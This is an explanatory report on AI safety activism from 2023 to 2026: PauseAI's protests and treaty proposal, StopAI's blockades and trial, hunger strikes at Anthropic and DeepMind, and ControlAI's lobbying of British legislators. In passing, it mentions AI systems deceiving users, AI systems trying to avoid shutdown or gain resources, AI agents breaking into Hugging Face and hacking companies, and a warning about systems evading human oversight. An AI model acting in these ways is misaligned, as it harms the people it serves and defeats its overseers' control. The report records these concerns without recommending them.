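# AI safety activism: PauseAI, StopAI, hunger strikes and ControlAI, 2023 to 2026

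## How the protest campaign began, 2023 to mid-2025

AI safety activism is public campaigning by people who fear that humanity could lose control of advanced artificial intelligence. It took shape in the spring of 2023. PauseAI, an international organisation founded in the Netherlands, holds legal demonstrations. StopAI, a smaller group in the San Francisco Bay Area, blockaded the offices of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. ControlAI briefs legislators. All three want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking.

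Activists usually target frontier AI, a term for both the most capable general-purpose systems and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Even specialists understand little of how these systems work inside. Activists reason that a far more capable system could pursue aims its makers never intended and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something equally permanent. Experts disagree about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are often called the godfathers of deep learning, the technique behind current AI. Hinton and Bengio believe extinction is possible. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, complained that people were exploiting fear of the technology, as Gordon reported in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024).

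A pause in AI development became a public demand in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk signed it, and by late May it had more than 27,000 signatures. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that no executive could slow down alone against shareholders' wishes, but that public pressure on the whole industry might let them all stop together.

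Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. On 30 May, Altman, Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a different, 22-word statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) noted that this statement did not call for a pause.

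### From two protesters to sixty

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. He had worried about AI since reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. PauseAI took its name from the open letter. Its *About Us* page describes the 23 May protest at Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels as its first public action, but an earlier PauseAI list includes protests outside Google DeepMind in London from 19 May and outside OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May.

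These protests were tiny. In *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK, recalled that only he and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, attended the first DeepMind protest. Politico counted five protesters in Brussels. PauseAI (2023) had picked Microsoft because of its $13 billion investment in OpenAI, but addressed its demand to governments. In its press release, PauseAI argued that governments should hold an international summit because companies would not voluntarily give up a competitive position and countries also had reasons not to go first.

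The British government hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, though a handful of demonstrators is unlikely to have persuaded it to do so. PauseAI protested outside. Meindertsma regarded the declaration that governments signed there as a small first step and asked for binding treaties. He cited as precedents the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the ban on blinding laser weapons.

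In February 2024 members gathered at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, partly because the company had changed a policy that barred military uses of its models. The headlines that PauseAI collected afterwards focus on the Pentagon and hardly mention extinction. Protesters had similarly mixed grievances on 13 May 2024, when they came out in thirteen countries a week before the Seoul summit. Gordon found about 20 people outside the science ministry in London. One was Tara Steele, a freelance writer who had lost work since ChatGPT appeared but came mainly because she feared more dangerous systems. PauseAI coordinated a larger international protest for the Paris summit of February 2025, with Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo joining in.

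The next big action was over a narrower complaint. At Seoul, Google and other companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that no government enforces. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* concentrates on two of them. Signatories promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, considering outside evaluations where appropriate, and to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders played in the assessment. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro free to everyone and published nothing about safety testing. A Google manager said the release was only "experimental". On 9 April, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) drew wider attention to the missing report. A week later Google issued a short safety report that did not mention outside testers, and on 28 April it added a mention of some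 without naming them.

PauseAI accused Google of breaking the spirit of the first promise and the letter of the second. The second charge is stronger, because Google did not answer when reporters asked directly whether the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, had been involved. On the first, Google said it had tested the model before release, which would mean it initially withheld only the evidence, and the dispute over timing depends on whether an "experimental" release counts as deployment. In *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), PauseAI therefore demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for safety reports, and disclose who tested its models and when.

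About 60 people came to PauseAI's protest outside DeepMind's London office on 30 June 2025, though the group had advertised more than 100. It was still PauseAI's biggest protest to date, since no British one had reached 50 before, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, an account by the group's organiser. The conference PauseAI had just held in London helped turnout. PauseCon, its first training conference, had brought around 60 volunteers from several countries to the city, and they protested as part of the programme.

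In August, 60 British lawmakers took up the complaint by signing a PauseAI letter that accused Google of a breach of trust. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported Google's reply that it was keeping its commitments and that the institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. Google had finally named a government tester, but it did not say when the testing took place. Time magazine established that the institute did not have access to the model before its release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to its next model, Gemini 3 Pro. *One year of PauseAI UK* points out this sequence, but the timing is the only evidence that the two events were connected.

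### What PauseAI proposes

PauseAI (2024) set out its demand for a pause in a proposal updated that October. It argued that any country could pause immediately, and that the United States should because nearly all the leading companies are based there. But it thought no country or company would hold back for long while its rivals continued, so it mainly proposed a treaty that leaders would negotiate at a summit and every member of the United Nations would sign.

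The treaty would create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need its approval to train any model above a fairly modest size (PauseAI suggests a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) and again to release it. They would also have to guarantee safety before training any model that had more than 10¹² parameters, took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) to train, or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in medical images, would be exempt.

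Control over chips makes the limit enforceable, at least in principle. Training on this scale needs many specialised processors, and their supply chain is highly concentrated. Inspectors could track where the chips go, visit data centres and chip factories, monitor electricity use and reward whistleblowers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which Meindertsma co-wrote, developed the idea into a "Compute Pause Button", a system for blocking dangerous training runs by restricting access to computing power.

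Training could resume once developers knew how to guarantee safety. PauseAI accepts that this may never happen, in which case the ban would be permanent. It also wants strong democratic control over any system too powerful for one company or country to hold, so a technical solution alone would not be enough. Developers could release a finished model only if independent testers found no dangerous capabilities in it.

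PauseAI (2025) revised the plan the following February. It replaced the comparison with GPT-4 with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. That was roughly GPT-4's score. Three summits had produced nothing binding, so PauseAI now asked for a new treaty process that was fast, included the United States and China, and gave no single country a veto. It also wanted all countries to support the result. Those last two requirements are in tension, and the proposal has no mechanism for reconciling them.

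PauseAI acknowledges that better chips and algorithms keep lowering the cost of training, so somebody might one day build a dangerous system on consumer hardware. In response, it proposes considering limits on the publication of new training methods, much as states ban illegal pornography, and on progress in computer hardware. Such limits would be far more intrusive than supervising a few giant data centres, and they would affect people with no connection to frontier AI.

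### Rules, money and Holly Elmore

PauseAI prohibits violence and rejects law-breaking of any kind. Its protesters have had a written code of conduct since the Brussels demonstration. The British group also keeps its tone measured, partly because many of its members are new to campaigning and it hopes to attract more people like them.

PauseAI's leaders say it spent less than $600,000 in total from 2023 to mid-2026, across more than 15 countries. Its largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Volunteers started most of the national chapters, including those in France, Germany and Australia. The international organisation paid the British chapter's costs, about £100,000 a year. More recently, PauseAI has turned the chapters into a federation of separate legal bodies that raise their own money and share a charter and a brand.

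PauseAI US is not part of the federation. Holly Elmore, its founder and executive director, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and previously worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank. She enforced the rule on legality early on, when two members wanted to break the law in protest. "I kicked them out", she told Goldman. The two later founded StopAI.

PauseAI's international group still faces questions about PauseAI US, despite their separation. Effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources, supplies much of the AI safety community's money and staff. When PauseAI's leaders appealed for donations on the movement's online forum in mid-2026, a commenter objected that nobody could judge the organisation without understanding what PauseAI US had done. The commenter wrote that the two groups had developed together, and that a one-line note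 calling them distinct was not candid enough given how widely people were discussing the matter. A PauseAI staff member replied that the groups were separate, that the post was already very long, and that a fuller account would follow once colleagues had checked it for accuracy. The commenter doubted that the fuller account would appear.

### Whether to campaign in public at all

Before 2023, most people who worried about AI catastrophe took jobs at AI companies, did research, or advised governments through think tanks rather than protesting. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), this insider approach and a wish to be taken seriously made them cautious about campaigning. They also had something to lose, because they had colleagues at the companies that protesters would picket.

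Elmore argues that the decision belongs to the public and that citizens should press for it openly. In Washington, her group combined a demonstration on Capitol Hill with meetings with members of Congress, which she described as "democratic change through democratic means". To address the worry about respectability, PauseAI vets volunteers and tightly controls its message so that nobody confuses it with extremists.

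PauseAI's international leaders think quiet policy work falls short without public pressure. A legislator persuaded by an expert may still do nothing, because no voter has raised the subject and a powerful industry is lobbying against action. They say they encountered this problem when Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them and asked for more public support. In their view, protesters and policy experts need each other, because experts supply the argument and protesters make it safe for legislators to act on it. Meindertsma had made a public case for a pause in 2023 with Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about existential risks. The British prime minister and the UN secretary-general had already acknowledged the risk, as Barten and Meindertsma noted, but this had not led to a pause.

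In April 2023, 69% of Americans told the pollster YouGov that they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 61% did in July; a differently worded survey found 51%. Yet fewer than one in 200 named AI as the most important political issue. A sceptic can conclude that public opinion gives campaigners little influence. Campaigners reply that organising is meant to strengthen weak, scattered concern, which is plausible but was unproven when their largest crowd was 60 people.

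Protesting also takes time that many protesters could spend on safety research. Commenters on *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, disagreed over whether to value an afternoon's protest at the attendee's hourly wage. One doubted that people would otherwise have spent those hours working. Another said that an hour of protesting was more tiring than an hour of work and probably displaced more than an hour of it.

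### The precedent of genetically modified crops

A 2023 study examined whether demonstrations could lead the United States to impose an AI pause on its own within about five years. Its author, who had taken part in several AI protests, spent 70 to 80 hours reading about European campaigns against genetically modified (GM) crops, surveyed six historians, and then spent about ten more hours on research about protest movements.

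The European campaign against GM crops is an encouraging precedent for AI safety activists. In the mid-1980s most Europeans had barely heard of the technology. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece. Mad cow disease, the arrival of the first GM crops and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had set off a wave of hostile media coverage, although the disease and the cloning were unrelated to GM food. Campaigners persuaded supermarkets to drop GM products. Several governments, some with Green parties in office, banned crops that the European Union had approved, and by 1999 Europe had in effect stopped approving new ones.

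The author found some of the same conditions in AI. The public was already uneasy, small theatrical protests had attracted plenty of coverage in both cases, and biotechnology companies had probably lobbied harder in the 1990s than AI companies were lobbying in 2023. But AI protesters lacked allies in power, and the author thought this outweighed the rest. Consumer pressure also looked less promising, because AI companies were spending heavily at a loss and cared little about short-term sales. The author concluded that a pause would be hard to win soon, though protest might make other safety rules easier to pass, and advised activists to talk about injustice, name those responsible, ally with artists and leave chip factories alone. The author thought disrupting prominent AI events was worth considering, but the research on disruption was mixed and such protests might alienate sympathisers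 inside the companies.

The analogy is weakest on international politics. European governments could refuse GM crops one at a time and gave up little strategic advantage by doing so, whereas PauseAI itself says that a lasting pause needs a treaty, so the author limited the comparison to an American pause. The author also expected the judgement about lobbying to become outdated as investment grew. One reader objected that experts in plant biology overwhelmingly consider Europe's restrictions a mistake. The author agreed that Europe had over-regulated and conceded that the study should have mentioned the scientific consensus on safety. The precedent is still evidence that a protest movement can win, whether or not its demands are justified.

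Later events have given more support to the point about sudden shocks. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days in September 2026, after reports of AI agents hacking companies and new warnings about extinction. Three years of steady organising had not produced a response on that scale.

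## Blockades, trials and hunger strikes, 2024 to 2026

StopAI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, met through PauseAI and agreed that the danger from AI called for civil disobedience. According to Morgan's (2026) profile of the group in UnHerd, Reichstadter went on hunger strike for two weeks in Miami over climate change in 2022, then spent 28 hours that year on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court overturning Roe v. Wade. He came to San Francisco in 2024 after meeting Kirchner.

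StopAI wants a permanent, binding international ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI as capable as people at most mental tasks) and superintelligence. Unlike PauseAI, it would keep the ban even if companies learned to guarantee safety. Both demands would halt the same companies in the short run, and would differ in effect only if someone solved the safety problem.

StopAI argues on its website that nonviolent movements can win quickly when enough people cooperate, but it has never had many people. About 20 attended each of two press conferences it held at San Francisco's City Hall in 2026. Blockades suit a group of that size because a few people can close a door with a padlock.

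### The case against Wynd Kaufmyn

StopAI started blocking the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices in October 2024 and says it did so several times. One of its organisers went to jail over the blockade on Saturday, 22 February 2025. Protesters chained and padlocked the front door and sat down in front of it, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. OpenAI called the police. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain.

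Three activists faced charges in November 2025, when the court postponed the trial at a hearing (Levy, 2025, *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*). Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties, was eventually the first to be tried. Prosecutors charged her with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot.

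StopAI hoped to use the trial to argue that AI is dangerous. Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned a necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater and imminent harm. In California a defendant normally has to show an emergency and the lack of an adequate legal alternative. Both are difficult for StopAI to show, because people who take extinction seriously still disagree about when it might come, and the police had offered the protesters a lawful place to stand a few feet away. Kaufmyn's side could reply that lawful protest had not slowed the companies down, and that Sam Altman had described the worst case as "lights out for all of us".

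The defence wanted Altman to testify. In November 2025 an investigator went on stage and served him with a subpoena during an appearance with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. StopAI took credit and announced that, for the first time, a jury of ordinary people would consider whether AI threatened humanity with extinction. A judge quashed the subpoena in December. When the trial opened, Kaufmyn still hoped to have it reissued, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that responded to StopAI's invitation to a press conference that morning.

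Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified as an expert witness, but in June 2026 the jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts. Mishaan later said that Judge Michael Begert had dismissed one count, interfering with a business, because of concerns about free speech under the First Amendment. This explains why Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) listed only three convictions.

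Kaufmyn said the verdict, after Russell's testimony, "made me disappointed in humans". The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, thought the jury had rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety for a cause. Both may be reading too much into the verdict. Neither Jenkins's announcement nor Gazetteer SF's report on the sentencing mentions whether the judge let the jury consider a necessity defense. If he did not, the jurors had only to decide whether Kaufmyn had blocked the door and refused to leave, and we can't infer from their verdict what they thought of the danger from AI.

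The court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. It also imposed fines and fees, which she could settle with 128 hours of community service. Each day in custody counted as two, so she had to serve seven, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She began on 14 August. Her week in jail drew more attention abroad than her trial had at home. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) described her as the first person believed to have gone to jail for an anti-AI protest.

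As of June, Kaufmyn was the only StopAI member to have stood trial in San Francisco. In February 2026, Reichstadter was awaiting trial over the same protests at OpenAI. Kirchner had missed a court date, and by then nobody in the group knew where he was.

### Kirchner's disappearance

Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, took over as leader of StopAI in the autumn of 2025. He wanted to talk about more than extinction, because he thought people who became too frightened shut down. Kirchner, who was 27, thought the group was abandoning its message. Morgan reported that Kirchner stormed out of a planning meeting in November, came back to ask for access to StopAI's money, and hit Hall several times in the head when he refused. According to Hall, Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner later apologised, but StopAI expelled him.

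Kirchner then disappeared, along with his bicycle and camping gear. A StopAI member called the police as a precaution and said Kirchner might be a danger to people at AI companies. San Francisco police warned that he was a potentially violent threat to OpenAI, and the company locked down its offices. StopAI's members said they knew of no specific threat. The group published an account of what had happened and restated its commitment to nonviolence. Friends said Kirchner was under great strain and had become consumed by the thought that AI might harm his sister. He was still missing when Kaufmyn's trial opened, and she used her livestreamed press conference to ask him to get in touch.

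Some of StopAI's own circle blamed the way activists talk. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to the group, publicly urged people to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. StopAI's organisers also asked members of Extinction Rebellion, the British climate group, to help build a culture in which activists look after one another. Kaufmyn said that the group, whose banners had read "AI Will Kill Us All", wanted to be honest about the stakes without making the message "all doom".

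PauseAI condemned Kirchner's actions and stressed that it had no affiliation with him or StopAI. It had reason to worry about the radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme members raise or lower support for its moderates. Blockades might make PauseAI's legal demonstrations look reasonable by comparison, or they might persuade the public that everyone who fears AI is a fanatic.

Climate campaigners offer the nearest comparison. Cathy Rogers, a research consultant with Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer for *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that a key lesson from them was the value of varied strategies and tactics. Some climate groups made broad ideas such as a "climate emergency" mainstream while others pressed for specific changes. This supports variety in general but does not establish that chaining doors helps. Climate campaigners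 also had large, familiar organisations that the public could tell apart from the people blocking roads, whereas AI safety activism was so small in 2025 that one missing man could become its best-known member.

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Reichstadter, 45, had left StopAI in August 2025 amid internal disputes, so he was acting independently when he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 1 September. He told The San Francisco Standard, for its article *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, that he had eaten his last meal, chicken and pasta, the night before. During the strike he took only water, vitamins and electrolytes. On the first day he gave a security guard a letter asking Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a meeting.

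Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI and to use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations. He also wanted Amodei to explain what right he had to risk other people's lives. Amodei never replied. Reichstadter ended his hunger strike after 30 days, when he felt his body "beginning to shut down".

Within days, Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI safety researcher, began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Denys Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam to join him. Trazzi lasted about a week before he fainted, and two doctors advised him to stop. Sheremet, who had said he would stay for one to three weeks, continued to his sixteenth day.

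Trazzi asked for much less than Reichstadter, who was asking Anthropic to give up its business while its rivals carried on. In a statement reproduced in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025), Trazzi called on Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Hassabis could have committed to this conditional pause in one sentence, and DeepMind would not have had to stop development until the other companies agreed.

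Mikhail Samin, who also campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI, admired the strikers' courage but wished they had not started. He argued that a hunger strike works when the target could realistically grant the demand and the public will see the target as a villain for refusing. In his view, AI companies would not change course for a few outsiders, and Americans rarely hear about hunger strikes. Those who did hear of these would learn that somebody was very frightened but not why scientists were worried, which he thought was more likely to marginalise the cause than to spread it. He also feared for the strikers' health, and thought people who risk their lives for a cause have usually misjudged how much good it will do.

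Trazzi replied that most of this applied to Reichstadter. He said he was not calling Hassabis a villain, and that his demand fitted what Hassabis had already said about safety. He had given three interviews in a day, and Google and DeepMind employees had stopped to offer support. He considered the strike relatively safe, and medics nearby had offered to help. But he fainted a few days later, which suggests that Samin had the stronger argument about health.

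Samin did not think the smaller demand made the strike worthwhile. He argued that the other companies would never all agree to stop unless the American government made them, so a promise from DeepMind would only show where Hassabis stood. He would have asked Hassabis to call on the government to stop every company. Another participant in the debate thought the demand was clever precisely because DeepMind would give up little by accepting it, and activists could then present the acceptance as a victory.

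Trazzi's critics also pointed out that he was not prepared to starve to death, so DeepMind had no reason to give in. They thought that if he had been prepared to, the movement would have lost a capable person and DeepMind should still have ignored him. Trazzi answered that others might follow his example, and Sheremet did. One critic found this troubling, because a newcomer might take greater risks than the person who inspired him.

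Months later Trazzi answered Samin by releasing a 22-minute documentary about the strike. He was still confident that the strike had done more good than harm, and cited coverage by The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News as well as support from DeepMind employees. The coverage shows that the prediction that nobody would notice was wrong, but not whether viewers were persuaded or merely curious, and the sympathetic employees may have been worried about AI already. One commenter who had reviewed the research on large nonviolent protests was about 90% sure that they work, but thought that a hunger strike by a few people was too different for that evidence to apply.

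### Companies discuss a pause

DeepMind did not respond to the strikers. By June 2026, however, Hassabis had said he was open to a pause that applied to everyone. On 4 June, Anthropic published a statement close to what Trazzi had asked of DeepMind.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own more capable successors. The company said this had not happened yet but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems. A typical engineer was producing eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic conceded that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The company warned that humans might be more likely to lose control of AI if it could fully build its own successors.

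Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quoted Anthropic's argument that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier. Lawfare reported that, if there were a way to check compliance, the company expected to slow down or pause as long as "other developers at or near the frontier also did so in a verifiable manner". Anthropic would not go first, arguing that everyone could end up less safe if a slowdown let "the least cautious actors catch up".

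These conditions are stricter than Trazzi's. He wanted a promise that would take effect when the other major companies agreed. Anthropic wanted several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with a means of verification that does not yet exist. It also described what it expected to do, but made no binding promise. The Council on Foreign Relations called the proposal an extremely complex process of arms control. Samin's objection to Trazzi applies here too, since companies are unlikely to arrange all this without governments. In a report published the same day, OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules.

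The order of events is poor evidence that the hunger strikes led to Anthropic's statement. The statement came nine months after the strikes, and in that time the company's own data on AI-assisted research had become much more dramatic. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's leaders, gave a different motive in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), saying that the company wanted to "give people a sense of what's coming" and to brief lawmakers before the subject became widely discussed. A company might not admit to yielding to protesters, so the strikes may still have had some influence. But Reichstadter had asked Anthropic to stop immediately, and the company endorsed the weaker idea that Trazzi had put to a competitor. Trazzi had chosen his demand because it matched views that Hassabis already held, so a later favourable remark from Hassabis would be expected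 even without a hunger strike.

### From City Hall back to Anthropic

By then StopAI was shifting its protests from the companies to City Hall. After her sentencing, Kaufmyn said the group had begun demonstrating there because it was legislators who needed to stop AI development. She hoped to win over Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, whom she knew from her years at City College. Reichstadter fasted at City Hall in September 2026.

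Protesters returned to Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 19 November, the day of its stock market debut. More than 100 people gathered outside, many of them calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives", according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). In the afternoon, after most of the crowd had left, police arrested at least four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the lobby doors. A police lieutenant said all four would be given a ticket and a court date and then released, according to Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026). New York police also arrested at least four people at the Nasdaq building that day, but at a separate protest whose organisers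 were mainly worried about workers' pensions.

Four days later Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside the same San Francisco office. He wants Anthropic to "stop doing RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and said he could go 40 days or more without food. Sky Parker joined him for a planned four-day fast. Callender was on his tenth day when Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, described a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates consider the danger and how willing they are to take drastic measures.

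Callender published eight conditions and promised to stop if any one of them came true. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) set them out:

- Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products.
- Anthropic stops all its AI research, development and training, and spends 80% or more of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty between two countries.
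- Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training.
- California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement within the United States.
- Callender decides that he could spend his time better, for example on ways to improve human thinking.
- Somebody produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions.
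- Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
- Callender's health falls below limits that he has set himself.

The last condition addresses one of Samin's complaints, that nobody knew when the 2025 strikers would stop, but it also means Anthropic knows it can wait. The company could realistically meet only the first condition. Callender has some leverage on that one because Anthropic had already warned investors in its share prospectus that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and he is asking it to tell its customers too. The label would also have to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all try to gain resources or avoid being shut down, and mention the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If Anthropic agrees, Callender plans to take the same demand to OpenAI.

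## ControlAI's campaign in the British Parliament, 2024 to 2026

ControlAI lobbies legislators in private meetings rather than protesting against companies in the street. Andrea Miotti is its founder and chief executive. The group is a nonprofit that seeks donations, and it achieved its first year of results in Britain and abroad with fewer than 15 staff.

ControlAI's strategy rests on what Andrea Miotti (2026) calls the "awareness gap". On this theory, most decision-makers have never heard a plain account of the extinction risk from superintelligence, and no country will make the sacrifices needed to prevent it until they have. Once enough governments fear superintelligence as much as nuclear war, they could ban it at home and enforce a treaty with inspections and sanctions. Ignorance is the main obstacle in this theory, ahead of disagreement about the risk or a wish to share in the profits.

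### From a cold email to a signature

Leticia García Martínez has held more than 150 of ControlAI's meetings with British parliamentarians and their staff. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the group began with no contacts in Parliament and wrote to as many members as it could. Usually two staff members explained the danger to a parliamentarian and asked them to sign a public statement. They returned later with more specific requests, such as support for an amendment. She thinks meetings work better than research papers because a typical parliamentary office has two to five staff and no time to decipher technical work. Many parliamentarians were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users, no engineer has programmed it to.

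ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is four sentences long. It notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It praises specialised AI but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It calls on Britain to keep its promise, made in the governing Labour Party's manifesto, of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. ControlAI kept the word "extinction" even though staffers and MPs who saw the text early on predicted that nobody would sign anything containing it.

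ControlAI now asks for an outright ban, but a signature on the original statement is not evidence that a lawmaker supports one. The statement calls for regulation, and a lawmaker can agree that scientists have warned of extinction without sharing their view. García Martínez says that conversations moved on to prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the problem.

The first ten supporters were the hardest to win because nobody wanted to go first. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange. ControlAI also gave the public a tool for writing to their representatives and worked with video makers whose channels have more than 20 million subscribers in total.

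### Debates and a "kill switch"

García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024 and the systematic ones to November. ControlAI passed 100 supporters in December 2025, and that month some MPs used debates and newspaper articles to call for a ban.

Two debates followed in the House of Lords in January 2026, which required a minister to reply but could not change the law. On 8 January the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax asked what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI controllable. He cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, about autonomous systems that might evade human oversight (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 29 January the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence, and opened by thanking ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Both men are on ControlAI's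 list of supporters.

The campaign's first attempt to change the law came on 18 March, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. He had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help, and eleven MPs co-sponsored it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would have allowed ministers to acquire the power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, if AI contributed to a security failure that threatened catastrophe. They would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of using it. The amendment would also have required six-monthly reports on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence, but it would not have restricted AI development.

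MPs debated the amendment alongside many others on 16 June, according to Westminster Brief (2026). Sobel later urged the House of Lords to take it up in the autumn, which implies that the Commons had not adopted it.

### Counting the signatures

By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had 125 supporters, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The Westminster supporters were split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7%, had signed.

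These figures come from a study on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author, who took most of them from ControlAI. The group had held more than 160 meetings, which works out at almost 0.8 signatures per meeting. This ratio overstates what the meetings achieved, because some supporters signed by email or before their meeting started. ControlAI's own conversion rate, which excludes those people and anyone who already supported the cause, is 48.5%. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so about 47 supporters probably signed by another route. By the study's estimate, constituents' emails account for only five to ten of them, although British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list had sent more than 10,000 emails.

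Neither rate is a good guide to the rest of Parliament. Britain has about 1,700 national and devolved legislators, so 160 meetings could have reached at most about one in ten. Those who agree to discuss human extinction with a little-known group are probably more open to its message than those who decline or never reply, so meeting every MP would probably persuade fewer than half to sign. About half of this fairly receptive audience heard the argument and did not sign, which is some evidence against the theory of the awareness gap.

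The larger numbers in ControlAI's impact report include countries other than Britain. By March 2026 ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries, and the 160,000 messages from constituents went to both British and American politicians.

### How the campaign compares with others

lgonza and the co-author set ControlAI beside eight other British campaigns. Two of them did not recruit members of a parliament: Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months. The table shows the other six. Its yearly averages are simple divisions of the study's totals.

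| Campaign | Supporters | Period | Average per year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | about 3 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 | 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2, informal |
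| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 3–5 |
| Results UK (global poverty) | 375 | 40 years | 9 | 6–8 |

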